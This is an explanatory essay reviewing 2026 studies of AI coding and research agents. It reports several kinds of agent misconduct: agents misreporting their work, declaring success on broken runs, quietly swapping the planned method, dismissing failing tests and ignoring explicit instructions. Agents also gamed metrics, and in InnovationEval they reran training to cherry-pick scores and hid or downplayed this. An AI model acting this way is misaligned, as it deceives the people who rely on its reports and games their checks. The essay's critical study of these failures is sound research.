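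An agent that can't see the results has only its own tests to rely on, which puts it in roughly the position of a research agent without a benchmark. Across all ten agents, 62.7% of runs passed the first stage, but only 28.5% produced a whole feature that worked. For the best agent, which used Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 83.6% and 49.3%. On two-stage tasks, 44.4% of runs succeeded, compared with 1.5% on tasks with five or more stages.

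Some decline is unavoidable, because a longer feature has more parts that can fail. The study also has no runs of the same tasks with feedback, so the decline doesn't measure how much feedback would have helped. The stronger evidence is that agents did worse after failing a stage. Their code passed the next stage's tests of new behaviour 70.2% of the time after a passed stage and 22.6% of the time after a failed one.

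Some tasks are harder at every stage, which would produce a similar pattern. To allow for this, the researchers compared agents at the same stage of the same task and still found 72.6% for those that had passed the previous stage against 29.0% for those that had failed it. Stronger agents are more likely to have passed the previous stage, which could explain part of that gap, but each of the ten agents also did worse after its own failures.

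In the example above, an error can carry over from the first command to the second. If the first returns the wrong identifier, the second may wait for the wrong run, however well the agent writes the waiting code. Three language models labelled the agents' logs and found defects inherited from earlier stages in 72.9% of failed later stages. In 47.1%, an inherited defect was the entire cause. One of the researchers labelled a sample without seeing the models' answers and agreed with them about inheritance in all 90 cases.

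The reverse problem, in which new code breaks something that used to work, was much less common, occurring in only 3.3% of the runs whose finished feature passed its own tests. But agents rarely corrected existing errors. After a failed stage, they never noticed the earlier error in 94.9% of cases. They fixed it in 34 of the 50 cases where they did notice, so detection was a bigger obstacle than repair.

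### Why the agents' own tests didn't help

In 73.8% of stages, the last test the agent ran passed. But only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests of new behaviour, hardly better than the 50.4% for all stages. When an agent's own tests passed in the stage after a failure, that stage passed the hidden tests only 24.5% of the time.

An agent that misreads a requirement can write the same misreading into its test. If it thinks a command should return a name when the requirement asks for a number, it may write code that returns a name and a test that expects one. This resembles the check in Meiklejohn's project that compared two values from the same contaminated computation. Testing more of the requirements helped somewhat, but 45% of the stages in which the agent's tests touched every requirement still failed. The hidden tests seem to have been fair, since in a sample of 60 such conflicts,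 the first expectation the code failed was always stated in the requirements or followed from them or from the original code.

Agents also tended to dismiss test failures. The last test failed in 367 stages, and in 321 of these the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or predated it. Agents could have checked whether a failure predated their work by running the same test on the code from before the stage, but they did so in only 23 of the 321 cases.

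Agents' code can also get worse in other ways as it grows. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), agents repeatedly extended their own programs over 36 problems, and the share of duplicated or wasteful lines rose in 75.5% of runs. Prompts asking for better code cut the initial share by up to about a third, but it then grew just as fast as it did without them. The prompts also raised the average cost per stage by 12%.

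FeatureArc measures whether additions stay correct, but it can't measure whether they were worth making. People chose the requirements, and developers had already built each extension and kept it in a real project, so there was some reason to think each addition useful. A research agent has to come up with that reason itself. An agent could pass every FeatureArc test and still fill a research project with working modules that don't help answer any question anyone has asked.

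### How often additions are ungrounded

No published study seems to have directly measured how often research agents add ungrounded modules in open-ended projects. One way to do this would be to sort the modules that agents chose to write by whether a benchmark result, a theory or a source supported each one. Another would be to remove the modules one at a time and see what was lost. Several studies have measured something close.

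Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) at Microsoft applied the removal test to ordinary software in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* They took 7,660 agent-written changes that had already passed their tests, undid each block of new code separately and ran the tests again. If the tests still passed, the block counted as unneeded. On a set of mostly small repairs, an average of 11% of an agent's code blocks were unneeded, compared with 14% for human developers. On longer tasks that added features, the figures were 20% for agents and 22% for developers.

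So by this measure, agents were not clearly worse than people. The comparison on the small repairs reversed under a stricter check that also covered the code's behaviour, but that check favoured the developers because it used their solution as its standard. Some of the code counted as unneeded may also be needed, because tests don't cover everything a program should do. On the small repairs, 89% of the unneeded blocks changed the program's behaviour in some way.

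When the researchers asked the models to justify every change and drop any they couldn't justify, the models found only 35.5% of the unneeded code, and about a third of what they dropped was needed. This is discouraging for any scheme that relies on an agent to explain why its additions belong. On the longer tasks, the models that solved more problems also tended to leave more unneeded code, so better models alone may not fix the problem.

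Other figures look much worse because they are based on a different measure. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) examined only successful agent solutions that were longer than the human one, and used two language models to label them. The models flagged "scope creep" in 50–65% of these solutions, but a solution gets that label even if only a small part of it goes beyond the request.

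The closest evidence from research itself is very small. In *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2026), coding agents redesigned programs that control robots, mostly in simulation, and kept the designs that scored best. The researchers then tested 11 of the changes in those designs by adding each one alone to the original program and running it on test episodes not used in the search. Two changes raised the success rate by more than five percentage points, two lowered it by 3.6 and 7.0 points, and the other seven moved it by between −0.6 and +2.0 points, mostly too little to distinguish from chance variation.

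Most of the 11 changes therefore had no clear benefit on their own, even though they came from designs selected by benchmark score. The agents hadn't worked out which changes produced the gains. Some changes might help only in combination, which this test would miss. And 11 changes from a few selected designs can't show how often agents make changes with no clear benefit.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) studied 121 automated searches for better programs. In a typical search, about 30% of the lines an agent added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the search. The study also sorted the changes into nine types, such as bug fixes and adjustments to numerical settings, but did not sort them by the evidence for making them.

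All of these studies had tests or a score that could show the effect of a change. Open-ended projects usually lack these, but researchers could still sort their modules by the evidence for them. Zhang and colleagues released all 117 ResearchArena papers with their code and logs, so other researchers could check which components were supported by an ablation, a confirmed prediction or a real source.

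## Research questions with no score to optimize

When an agent in ResearchArena wrote a weak paper, either the idea or the execution could be at fault. Two other projects from 2026 make these easier to tell apart. In one, the research lab Lossfunk let agents propose ideas and asked outside experts about three of the four it pursued. In the other, researchers gave agents questions that human experts had already spent months answering. Some of the experiments produced measurable results, but the agents had no single number that measured how well they were answering the question.

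### Lossfunk's four attempts

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes a pipeline of six agents, all running Gemini 2.5 Pro. One agent combined two published papers into a research idea, another turned the idea into hypotheses, and a third wrote a detailed plan. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, then wrote and ran the code. The remaining agents evaluated the output, decided what to revise after a failure, and outlined the paper for Claude Code to write. All three models date from 2025 and are now old.

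The researchers started with more than 135 papers and narrowed the resulting ideas to four.

| Idea | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Teach game-playing programs to coordinate with unfamiliar partners | The agent wrote only a skeleton program and kept returning to an abandoned software library | Failed while running |
| Train a planner and a simulator together | The agent replaced the planner with an easier method | Failed at evaluation |
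| Train a simulator on what an image model notices instead of on exact pixels | The program used for comparison performed 95% below its published results | Failed at evaluation |
| Detect attacks on chatbots from inconsistent answers | The detector failed, and the agents studied why | Accepted at a conference |

### How the planner disappeared

The second idea involved a *world model*, a learned simulator that predicts the results of actions. A planner can use one to try out sequences of actions before choosing. Lossfunk's agents proposed training the planner and simulator together, so that the simulator would also learn from planning errors, and having the simulator represent several possible outcomes of each action. If a robot is crossing ice beside a pit, a simulator that predicts only the average outcome may make the edge look safe. With the small chance of slipping included, the planner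 would favour a longer path.

Two experts liked the idea but warned that it would be hard to implement. The agents nevertheless judged that it could be done in six hours on one graphics processor.

The coding agent began by simplifying the rule that updates the simulator during planning, but it got the mathematics wrong and the program failed. It then hit a second problem because the planner could handle only one situation at a time, while the training loop supplied them in batches. This multiplied the work so much that after an hour the program had completed less than 1% of its training steps. At that rate, a full run would have taken more than 100 hours, and the cloud service's time limits kept cutting runs off.

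The agent rewrote the training script around an *actor-critic* method, a standard approach in which one network chooses actions and another estimates how good they are. It could instead have repaired the batching, saved its progress between sessions or reported that the plan didn't fit the budget. In its log, the agent described the change as a "New Strategy" that kept the project's core idea and was far more efficient. The rewrite removed the search over future actions, which was half of what made the idea new, but the program was still called "Stochastic-DTS", where DTS stands for differentiable tree search.

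Trehan and Chopra call this *implementation drift*. When the planned method proves hard to run, the agent replaces it with something easier that still looks like the intended research. In Meiklejohn's first notebook the drift changed the question, whereas here the question stayed the same and the experiment stopped addressing it.

The evaluation agent wrote in its report that the name was a misnomer and that the code departed significantly from the hypothesis, but it also called the switch "pragmatic and technically sound". Meiklejohn's project had nothing that compared the written method with the code. In this case a language model made that comparison successfully, though only after the run was over.

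The original method would not have had a fair test either. The agents had chosen FrozenLake, a simple game about crossing ice without falling into a hole. Both the new planner and the existing one it was compared with had almost no accidents, so there was little room to show an improvement. The agents also used only one random seed.

Similar substitutions ruined the third idea. The agents needed a working copy of Dreamer, a well-known world-model program, for comparison. Dreamer learns by acting and seeing the results, but the plan called for training the copy on fixed recordings of random play. The coding agent rewrote Dreamer in a different software framework and accidentally fed it rewards of zero instead of the real ones. One line of code also cut off the new training signal the project was meant to test. The agents went ahead with the comparison anyway. The evaluation agent caught the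 problem because the copy fell 95% short of Dreamer's published results.

### Declaring success

Trehan and Chopra found that the agents repeatedly reported success despite obvious failures. The agents described degenerate outputs, such as an average error of exactly zero, as validation of a hypothesis. When writing papers, Claude Code called its work "the first ever paper" in an area or claimed "seminal contributions", whatever the results.

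Part of the cause was that the evaluation agent often relied on the coding agent's reports instead of reading the raw logs, so an optimistic report could lead it to treat a failed run as a finding. Trehan and Chopra also suspect that the models' training on human ratings, which rewards agreeable answers, contributed, but they didn't test this. Their advice to evaluate from raw data makes sense under either explanation.

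The agents needed human help with the same problem on the accepted paper, which was about *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get a language model past its safety training. They proposed to detect jailbreaks by sampling several answers to each prompt and grouping them by meaning. If a model sometimes refused and sometimes complied, the answers would fall into several groups, and the detector would flag the prompt.

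The detector missed 85–98% of the jailbreaks. The revision agent then changed the question from whether the detector worked to why it failed. Most of the misses (73–97%) occurred because well-trained models refuse in nearly the same words every time, and the detector treats consistent answers as a sign of a harmless prompt.

Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted the paper and 47 others from 254 valid submissions. The human reviewer and two of the three AI reviewers rated it a borderline accept, and the third AI reviewer rated it a strong accept. Before submission, the researchers spotted degenerate outputs that the agents had missed, and they toned down the draft's claims. They had also chosen this idea because it looked easiest to carry out.

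This project had public sets of labelled prompts to test against, so the agents could learn quickly that their first method didn't work. It also avoided training complicated models, which may have mattered more, but one success in four projects is too little evidence to tell.

### Shadow evaluations

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested newer agents with a method they call *shadow evaluation*. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and one of the paper's authors graded the result as they would a conference submission.

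Because the papers were unpublished, the agent couldn't have looked up the findings or learned them in training. The graders also knew the question far better than an ordinary reviewer. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, in 2014 and 2021, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers to conferences and mention only the ones that get in.

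For the first question, the agent had to find out whether directions in a language model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, could be used to describe, measure and control the personality it displays. For example, training a model further on formal text changes its weights, and researchers can treat that change as a direction for "formal".

The second concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Its accuracy can drop without warning when new data differ from its examples, for instance if a hospital starts admitting a different kind of patient. The agent had to design an alarm that detected such drops without access to the right answers, did not go off when changes in the data were harmless, and used a distinctive property of this kind of model.

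Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in a general-purpose harness called OpenClaw. Each had six days, $3,000 of credit for the language model, further credit for GPUs, and web access. A helper agent reviewed drafts like a conference referee, and the agents could also use three outside AI reviewing tools. The researchers added the sixth day because both agents were finishing with papers that their own reviewer rated "Weak Reject". The researchers also fixed a bug in the harness and asked for a more readable final version.

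David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute gave the personality paper 2 out of 6, a reject. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto gave the TabPFN paper 1, a strong reject. The agents had run hundreds of experiments and solved every technical problem except the harness bug. Both graders thought the agents had started with sensible hypotheses, much like their own early ideas, and were impressed by the literature reviews. But they objected to the agents' choice of data and experiments, their conclusions and their writing.

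### Five ways the agents failed

Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring failures from the logs, the first being poor judgment about what makes research convincing. The personality agent picked five traits by hand and measured them mainly by counting words from a list for each trait. A model trained on formal text will use more formal words, so this measure can make the method look more effective than it is. In its final review, the agent called the chosen traits "the friendliest possible case", but it submitted the paper anyway.

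The agents also responded unimaginatively to criticism. In the TabPFN run, ten rounds of AI review each ended in "Weak Reject", and the agent mostly narrowed its claims and added caveats. The AI reviews included many of the objections that the human graders later raised, but mixed them with minor complaints, and the agent gave both about the same weight.

The agents also didn't start again when an approach failed. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within fourteen hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but settled on arguing that no alarm based on the model's internal signals could beat ordinary methods. Nguyen agreed from experience that the signals the agent had tried don't work, but called the general conclusion "a huge leap". The agent had to hand in something, which may have pushed it towards a negative paper.

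Both agents managed their resources badly. They often checked their time and spending, but left more than half of their language-model credit unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewer rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents misjudge what they can do in an hour because they learned from text by people, who work much more slowly.

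The last failure was *instruction drift*, in which an agent follows explicit instructions less and less as a run goes on. The personality agent planned to spend 36–48 hours comparing three methods. It got some positive results from the first and stopped exploring after five hours. A gate was supposed to prevent writing during the first 48 hours, but a helper agent could lift it by judging that there had been enough exploration. Both final papers also ran over the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

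Kirgis and colleagues attribute instruction drift to the way harnesses handle long runs. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. When the window fills up, the harness replaces the older text with a summary, and instructions can get lost. That is a plausible cause, but a short script could enforce the page limit without relying on the agent's memory, by rejecting any draft longer than nine pages.

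### The check with a second agent

To see whether OpenClaw was the problem, the researchers repeated the TabPFN project with the same time and language-model budgets, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's own harness, Codex. The new agent again ran experiments too small for their purpose, made no new contribution and reported a negative finding. It did improve on the first agent, which had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts, by finding and using a dataset with a real shift.

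This agent had the opposite resource problem. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left for scaling up its chosen method or writing the paper. Kirgis and colleagues classify both runs' problems as poor awareness of resources. That category covers both spending too little and spending too fast, so two runs can easily fall into it, and their agreement is weaker evidence of a shared failure than it seems. Kirgis and colleagues report no grade from Nguyen for this paper.

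### Weak models or missing scores

The table sets the failures in the two projects side by side.

| | Lossfunk's agents | Opus 4.8 in the shadow evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Outdated libraries, false rewards, crashes | Agents fixed almost every problem |
| Planned method | Replaced in three of four projects | Early hypotheses dropped after small tests |
| Instructions | Lost track of settings and early files | Ignored limits on length and exploration time |
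| Experimental design | One random seed, a game that was too easy | Hand-picked traits, mostly artificial data |
| Reporting | Success declared despite broken runs | Honest about results, but one sweeping negative claim |

The engineering failures seem to occur mostly in weak models, though the later agents also had much more computing power and a different harness. Reporting also improved. In the shadow evaluations, the researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. Helper agents did misreport results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to double-check them, caught all five. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a study of eight systems on 100 research tasks, supports the same division, because all eight shared the core failures but fabricated at substantially different rates.

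Implementation drift also happens when the answer is already known. When agents tried to reproduce published results in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026), the most common failures were incomplete procedures and departures from the required method. The study's automatic evaluator and human experts agreed only moderately on these labels, so they show a broad trend at best. A known answer doesn't make a long calculation easier to run, and an agent under time pressure can still take a shortcut. Better diagnosis of failed experiments doesn't remove the problem either. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) presents a system that recovers from such failures more often, but names faithful implementation as one of the main remaining limits.

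A missing score better explains the failure to start again. In Karpathy's autoresearch, the agent can try an alternative in five minutes and learn at once whether it is better. The TabPFN agent could score each alarm it built. The one it recommended scored 0.76 on artificial shifts and 0.60 on real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the agent had no way to measure whether a seventh approach was worth another forty hours.

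The AI reviews gave the agents a rough score, but the agents never responded by starting over, so the lack of a score can't be the whole explanation. A verdict of "Weak Reject" marks a paper as not good enough but doesn't identify a different project that would be better. The verdicts were also too lenient, since the graders thought both papers were much worse. Because both papers were bad, the study can't show whether the AI reviewer would have recognized a good one.

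A comparison with Lossfunk's jailbreak paper suggests that giving up on a positive result wasn't the mistake in itself. In both cases an agent's method failed and it wrote about the failure. Lossfunk's agents looked for the cause, measured how many of the misses it explained, and limited the final claim to one version of the detector. The TabPFN agent went from a handful of failures to a claim about all possible signals. (The jailbreak paper also faced a less demanding conference and had human editing, so the difference in verdicts isn't due to the reasoning alone.)

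Neither project gave the same agent the same question both with and without a usable score, which would be necessary to separate the two causes properly.

### How far the results reach

Both projects show that the failures happen, but they are too small to show how often. Lossfunk tried four ideas and kept no systematic record of which changes to its pipeline helped. The shadow evaluations cover two questions and five runs, including two early trials without extended reasoning. No one gave a human researcher the same six days, so the grades compare the agents with teams that had worked for months.

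The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question. They also co-authored the evaluation. In their essay about the study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate over self-improving AI, which could have influenced the work. They want people who disagree with them on the core team for future evaluations.

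Bias probably doesn't explain the main result. The agents' own reviewer never accepted either paper, and many of its complaints matched the graders'. Before seeing any results, twelve collaborators also estimated the chance of at least a weak accept, and their median was 30%. Nearly all of them expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, which didn't happen. Outsiders can check the agent's paper and detailed logs for one of the two projects. The researchers withheld those for the other project because the original human paper was still unpublished.

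The harness may account for some of the failures. An expert cited in Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news story, thought the system had too few guardrails and that a stricter harness would solve some of its problems. After their early trials, Kirgis and colleagues had asked Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, to improve the harness. It made broad changes based on a single run, and none seemed to address the main failures. This was only one attempt, so a better harness may still be possible. They couldn't test Fable 5 as the researcher because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

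Developers have since released stronger models and changed how they handle long runs. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Codex can now keep notes across context windows and search earlier ones, so it no longer has to rely on repeated summaries. This could reduce instruction drift caused by forgetting, but it wouldn't obviously help an agent that ignores an instruction still in its context.

Newer agents also seem to make better use of criticism. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a critic raised 21 to 26 points in each run, and the research agents adopted most of them. In one run, they replaced a measure of smoothness with a count of false alarms and misses in later years that they had not used for calibration. The shadow agents would probably have added a caveat instead of changing the experiment. But the critic never changed which question the agents pursued. Hall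 and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar split in political economy, where the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published but mostly failed to pick better questions.

Two other evaluations from October 2026 set agents open research problems. *Into the Unknown* (2026) gives agents a research direction from an original paper's author, and warns that a convincing write-up can describe experiments the agent never ran. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, reported that the best agents achieved only 15% of the improvement from a method devised by people. Neither repeats the shadow evaluations, and no repeat seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Kirgis and colleagues plan one with more papers, better harnesses and the models GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5.

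## What a benchmark prevents and what it does not

If the lack of a score caused some of the failures in open-ended research, agents should do better when they have one, and on some problems they do. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight research problems from AI development, each with a fixed score. Each model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent carried out the experiments for all of them. The best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score, though the 95% interval is wide (1.15 to 4.37). Each of the model's runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the expert's. The models didn't have to decide which problem to work on or how to measure success.

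Amazon's experience with scored research over a longer period was more mixed.

### Twelve weeks of book recommendations

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes using Karpathy's loop for twelve weeks on two parts of Amazon's book recommendation system. The agents ran more than 220 experiments.

System A gives each book an *embedding*, a list of 128 numbers, so that books bought by the same customers end up close together. For each book a customer bought, the program finds the six nearest other books. Its score, Recall@6, is how often those six include the customer's next purchase. Scores are low because the program gets only six guesses among tens of millions of books. A version that took four engineer-weeks to tune by hand reached 3.79%. Over the 11 dates on which the team tested it, the agents' final version averaged 6.18% (1.63 times the hand-tuned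 score), with a best of 6.90% (1.82 times the hand-tuned score).

System B gives each book a code with several levels, a little like a bookshop's section, shelf and place on the shelf. Its main score, weighted coherence, measures how similar the books in each group are. The top level counts for half of the score, the second for 30% and the third for 20%. The agents raised the score from 0.348 to 0.735.

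System A uses Karpathy's keep-or-discard rule, except that a new script must beat the old one by a set margin. If it doesn't, the next round starts from the old script, without the agent's changes. This works even if the agent never recognizes that its idea was useless. In ResearchArena, Kimi Code could describe a component in its paper without having tested it, but in System A an unhelpful component would usually be gone by the next round.

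However, the rule applies to whole scripts, not to individual additions. Suppose a new version contains one component that raises Recall@6 by 0.4 points and another that lowers it by 0.1. The version gains 0.3 points, so both components stay. System A's agent rewrote the entire training script every round, which makes such mixtures of helpful and harmful components likely. Testing the components separately would identify the harmful one, but each test would take 9 to 19 hours.

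The rule can also reject useful work. During an unrelated experiment, the agent noticed that about 83% of the books had no embedding, because the purchase data didn't link them to any other book. It wrote a fallback that computed an embedding from a book's text, which raised coverage from about 17% of the catalogue to nearly all of it. The fallback did not improve Recall@6, and Chandran and colleagues note that there is a trade-off between coverage and recall. A strict keep-or-discard rule would therefore have rejected it. The case for keeping it was the number of books that had no embedding. Nobody had asked the agent to look for this gap, although its instructions included the statistics that revealed it.

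### Where the budget went

Many experiments never produced a score. In System A, 18% failed because of faults such as crashes and memory problems. One bug sent 70 million pieces of text to a single graphics processor for more than ten hours and left the others idle. In one series of 30 experiments on System B, 11 in a row failed because the scoring program could not process a tenfold larger batch of book codes within its ten-minute limit, and the agent kept going until a person intervened.

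Agents also repeated experiments that had already failed. Training System B for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, made the model *overfit*, or learn the quirks of its training examples. The instruction file included the line "100 epochs causes overfitting—do not re-test." The agent tried 100 epochs at least six more times anyway, reasoning that the circumstances were now different. The setting was rejected on its score every time, so the final model was unharmed, but the experiments were wasted. A short script could have blocked any run of 100 epochs, as with the page limit in the shadow evaluations, but an agent could still have tried nearby values such as 99.

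A third problem was stagnation. Five consecutive experiments on System B changed the coherence score by no more than 0.008, and the agent kept making small adjustments to the same design. It also took little account of how much computing an experiment needed relative to what it might reveal, which Chandran and colleagues count as a separate failure. The agent treated a 15-hour job on several processors much like a half-hour test. On System B, it spent ten experiments in a row on an extra training signal that hardly improved how well the groups matched book genres.

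These four failures mostly wasted time and money. The score still kept bad versions out.

### A score that rises for the wrong reason

The fifth failure affected the result itself. The agent found that it could raise System B's coherence by allowing more codes, which divided the books into smaller groups. For example, a thousand crime novels in one group might have an average similarity of 0.5. Pairing each novel with its closest match might raise the average to 0.9, but a reader who opened a group would find only two books. At Amazon, many of the deepest groups shrank to a single book.

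Chandran and colleagues call this *metric fixation*, meaning that the agent improves the measure it has been given without checking whether that measure captures what people want. They list agents' inability to edit the scoring program as a protection against gaming, but here the agent didn't need to edit anything. The program correctly scored the groups as more coherent, but they were no use for browsing.

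The team responded by limiting the number of levels and adding a measure of whether the groups were usable. It then had three targets: coherence, genre purity and the median size of a group. None of the 15 series of experiments met all three at once. Chandran and colleagues conclude that the conflict between the targets is structural, and a researcher designed a way around it outside the model. They may be right, but more than 150 failures by one kind of search don't prove that no solution exists. The TabPFN agent drew a similarly unproven conclusion from far fewer failures. System B's history is also a reason for caution. Its best coherence score fell from 0.692 to 0.633 in one phase, then reached 0.735 after a researcher changed the input data.

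*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that every kind of self-improving system it covered depends on how reliable its evaluator is. It treats deciding what is worth evaluating as a separate, earlier problem. Metric fixation is part of that earlier problem, so a more accurate coherence score would not have solved it. System A may have a milder form of metric fixation, because the team has not yet checked whether better Recall@6 leads customers to buy more or choose better books, though trials with customers are under way.

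### Prevent, persist and redirect

Amazon's remedies follow three principles, one of which is to prevent wasted runs. To do this, the team gave System A a second agent, the Code Fixer, which rewrites each script before it runs. In its first use, it corrected 14 bugs, including one that would have run an eight-processor job on a single processor. An earlier reviewing agent had only described the bugs and left the researcher agent to fix them, but the reviewer produced unreadable output 14 times in a row, and the researcher agent put the same forbidden file operation back into its code six times.

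Chandran and colleagues stored the instruction file where every new job could read it, so that findings would persist. They say this reduced repeated experiments, but the agent's six attempts at 100 epochs show how easily it could ignore the file. They also had no comparable campaign without the file.

A third agent, the Criticizer, *redirects* the search when the best score has risen by less than 8% over five rounds. It suggests a new direction in a few sentences and leaves the code to the researcher agent. When System A's Recall@6 was stuck at 5.48%, the Criticizer attributed the problem to the input data, not the model. The researcher agent then built a description of each book from the books that customers bought with it and the books bought with those. Recall@6 rose to 5.98% within three rounds.

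| System A setup | Best Recall@6 |
|---|---|
| Version tuned by engineers | 3.79% |
| Agent that could change only settings and model architecture | 3.73% |
| Agent that could rewrite the code | 4.17% |
| With the Code Fixer | 5.48% |
| With the Code Fixer and the Criticizer | 6.90% |

The table can't show how much each helper contributed, because the later setups also built on everything the agents had already found, as Chandran and colleagues acknowledge. The last figure is from the best test date, and they don't give averages over the same dates for the other rows. The jump after the Criticizer's advice is better evidence, though it is a single episode.

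System B had neither helper. When an experiment went wrong, software restored the previous version, and a person chose new directions between series. The team considered this enough because an experiment on System A cost about 760 times as much as one on System B.

A rough calculation supports them. Suppose an experiment costs $760 on System A and $1 on System B, and 18% of experiments fail on each. A $2 check that prevents every failure would save an average of $137 per experiment on System A, but only 18 cents on System B. It would pay for itself once an experiment cost more than about $11. Chandran and colleagues present this principle as an observation from two systems, and they did not try the Code Fixer on the cheap one. The principle also covers only wasted computing. If a false result from a cheap experiment goes unnoticed, the harm depends on how people later use it, so a check for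 false results may be worth its price even when runs cost almost nothing.

### Choosing the best of many runs

Agents can also get a better score from luck alone. In InnovationEval, Owen and Bye of the research group Epoch AI asked two agents, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a new way of improving a language model after its main training. The new method had to beat a strong existing one. Each agent had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Owen and Bye then compared the agents' gains with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-devised technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper.

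Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But it also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the method, 15% remained. Fable 5's method brought no improvement at all. (Anthropic's limits on Fable 5's abilities in AI research may have held it back.)

Both agents had reported better results than these. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and used the ones that happened to score well. Their logs show that they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). In its write-up, it mentioned the reruns only in passing and for only some of the measures. Sol did not mention its reruns in its write-up.

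The size of the effect is easy to estimate. Suppose a training method scores 50 on average, and chance differences between runs have a standard deviation of 1 point. An agent makes a change that does nothing, trains the model several times and reports the best score. If the scores follow a bell curve and the runs are independent, the results look like this:

| Runs | Average best score | Chance that the best is 52 or more |
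|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 2% |
| 5 | 51.2 | 11% |
| 20 | 51.9 | 37% |
| 100 | 52.5 | 90% |

With 20 runs, the useless change appears to add almost 2 points. Retrying a failed addition until it passes creates the same problem, and more computing power makes it worse because the agent can do more runs.

The luckiest run may have produced a slightly better model, if the luck came from training rather than testing. Someone who needed only that model could reasonably keep it. But the InnovationEval task was to produce a method, and the next person to use this method would on average get 50 again.

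The usual protection is to choose a version first, then train it again several times from new random starting points and report the average of the new runs. Prime Intellect, an AI company, uses a similar safeguard in its test of agents that try to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents must bring the *mean* error below a target, and the result must meet a set threshold for statistical significance. Amazon's 1.82-fold lift is a mild, openly reported case of the same selection. When the average is 6.18%, the best of 11 dates would typically be around 6.6% by chance alone.

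The InnovationEval score also couldn't show where an idea came from. Both agents overstated the originality of their methods, although their own reasoning showed that they had built on existing work. Owen and Bye later tested GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. It got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, which it never named, but still fell short of the original. So did Fable 5 when given the paper's text. InnovationEval has so far covered only one research problem, so these results provide little evidence of how often agents behave this way on others.

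### Right results with wrong explanations

A result can also hold up when repeated and still come with a false explanation. In *Position*, Eulig (2026) gave coding agents a simulation of a light detector buried in Antarctic-style glacial ice. Muons and electrons produce flashes of light as they pass the detector, and the agents had to find out whether the photons' arrival times could reveal which kind of particle had passed.

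A muon travels in a straight line and gives off light at a fixed angle, so light from the part of its track aimed at the detector arrives in a sharp first burst. An electron sets off a compact shower of other particles, whose light is more spread out in time. One good way to tell them apart is therefore the share of an event's photons that arrive within one nanosecond of the first. At 10 metres, this share averaged 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons.

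Eulig ran 28 attempts, 20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight with two Gemini 2.5 models. In seven of them, four by Claude and three by Gemini, the agent reached a result that looked right and defended it with a wrong explanation.

Three of the Claude agents made the same mistake of counting the photons in the first 20–25% of each event's own time range instead of in a fixed nanosecond. At 10 metres this separated the particles well, with averages of 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons. The agents concluded that electrons produce the sharper first burst, but muons do.

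The agents' measure worked because electron events had more photons. At that distance, a typical electron event had 114 and a typical muon event 14. In an invented example, nearly all of an electron event's photons arrive within 15 nanoseconds, but one takes 80. The first quarter of that range lasts 20 nanoseconds and contains almost all of them. A muon event has fewer photons, so it is less likely to have a late one. If its last photon arrives at 20 nanoseconds, the first quarter lasts only 5 and excludes many of the others. At 25 metres, where both particles produced about four photons per event, the measure was 0.51 for each.

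A benchmark that tested the agents' programs at 10 metres would have correctly passed them, because they can tell the particles apart at that distance. That score would not have supported the claim about the first burst. The agents limited their claims about where the measure works, but this didn't correct their explanation of why it works.

Another Claude agent received background notes containing a false statement about electrons, and it rejected the statement after checking the data. It then chose a different measure, the spread of arrival times, and said that a muon's path creates a spread of 10–15 nanoseconds. It tested this claim less carefully than the one in the notes. In its own table, the spread was 6.73 nanoseconds for muons at 10 metres, barely more than the 6.52 for electrons.

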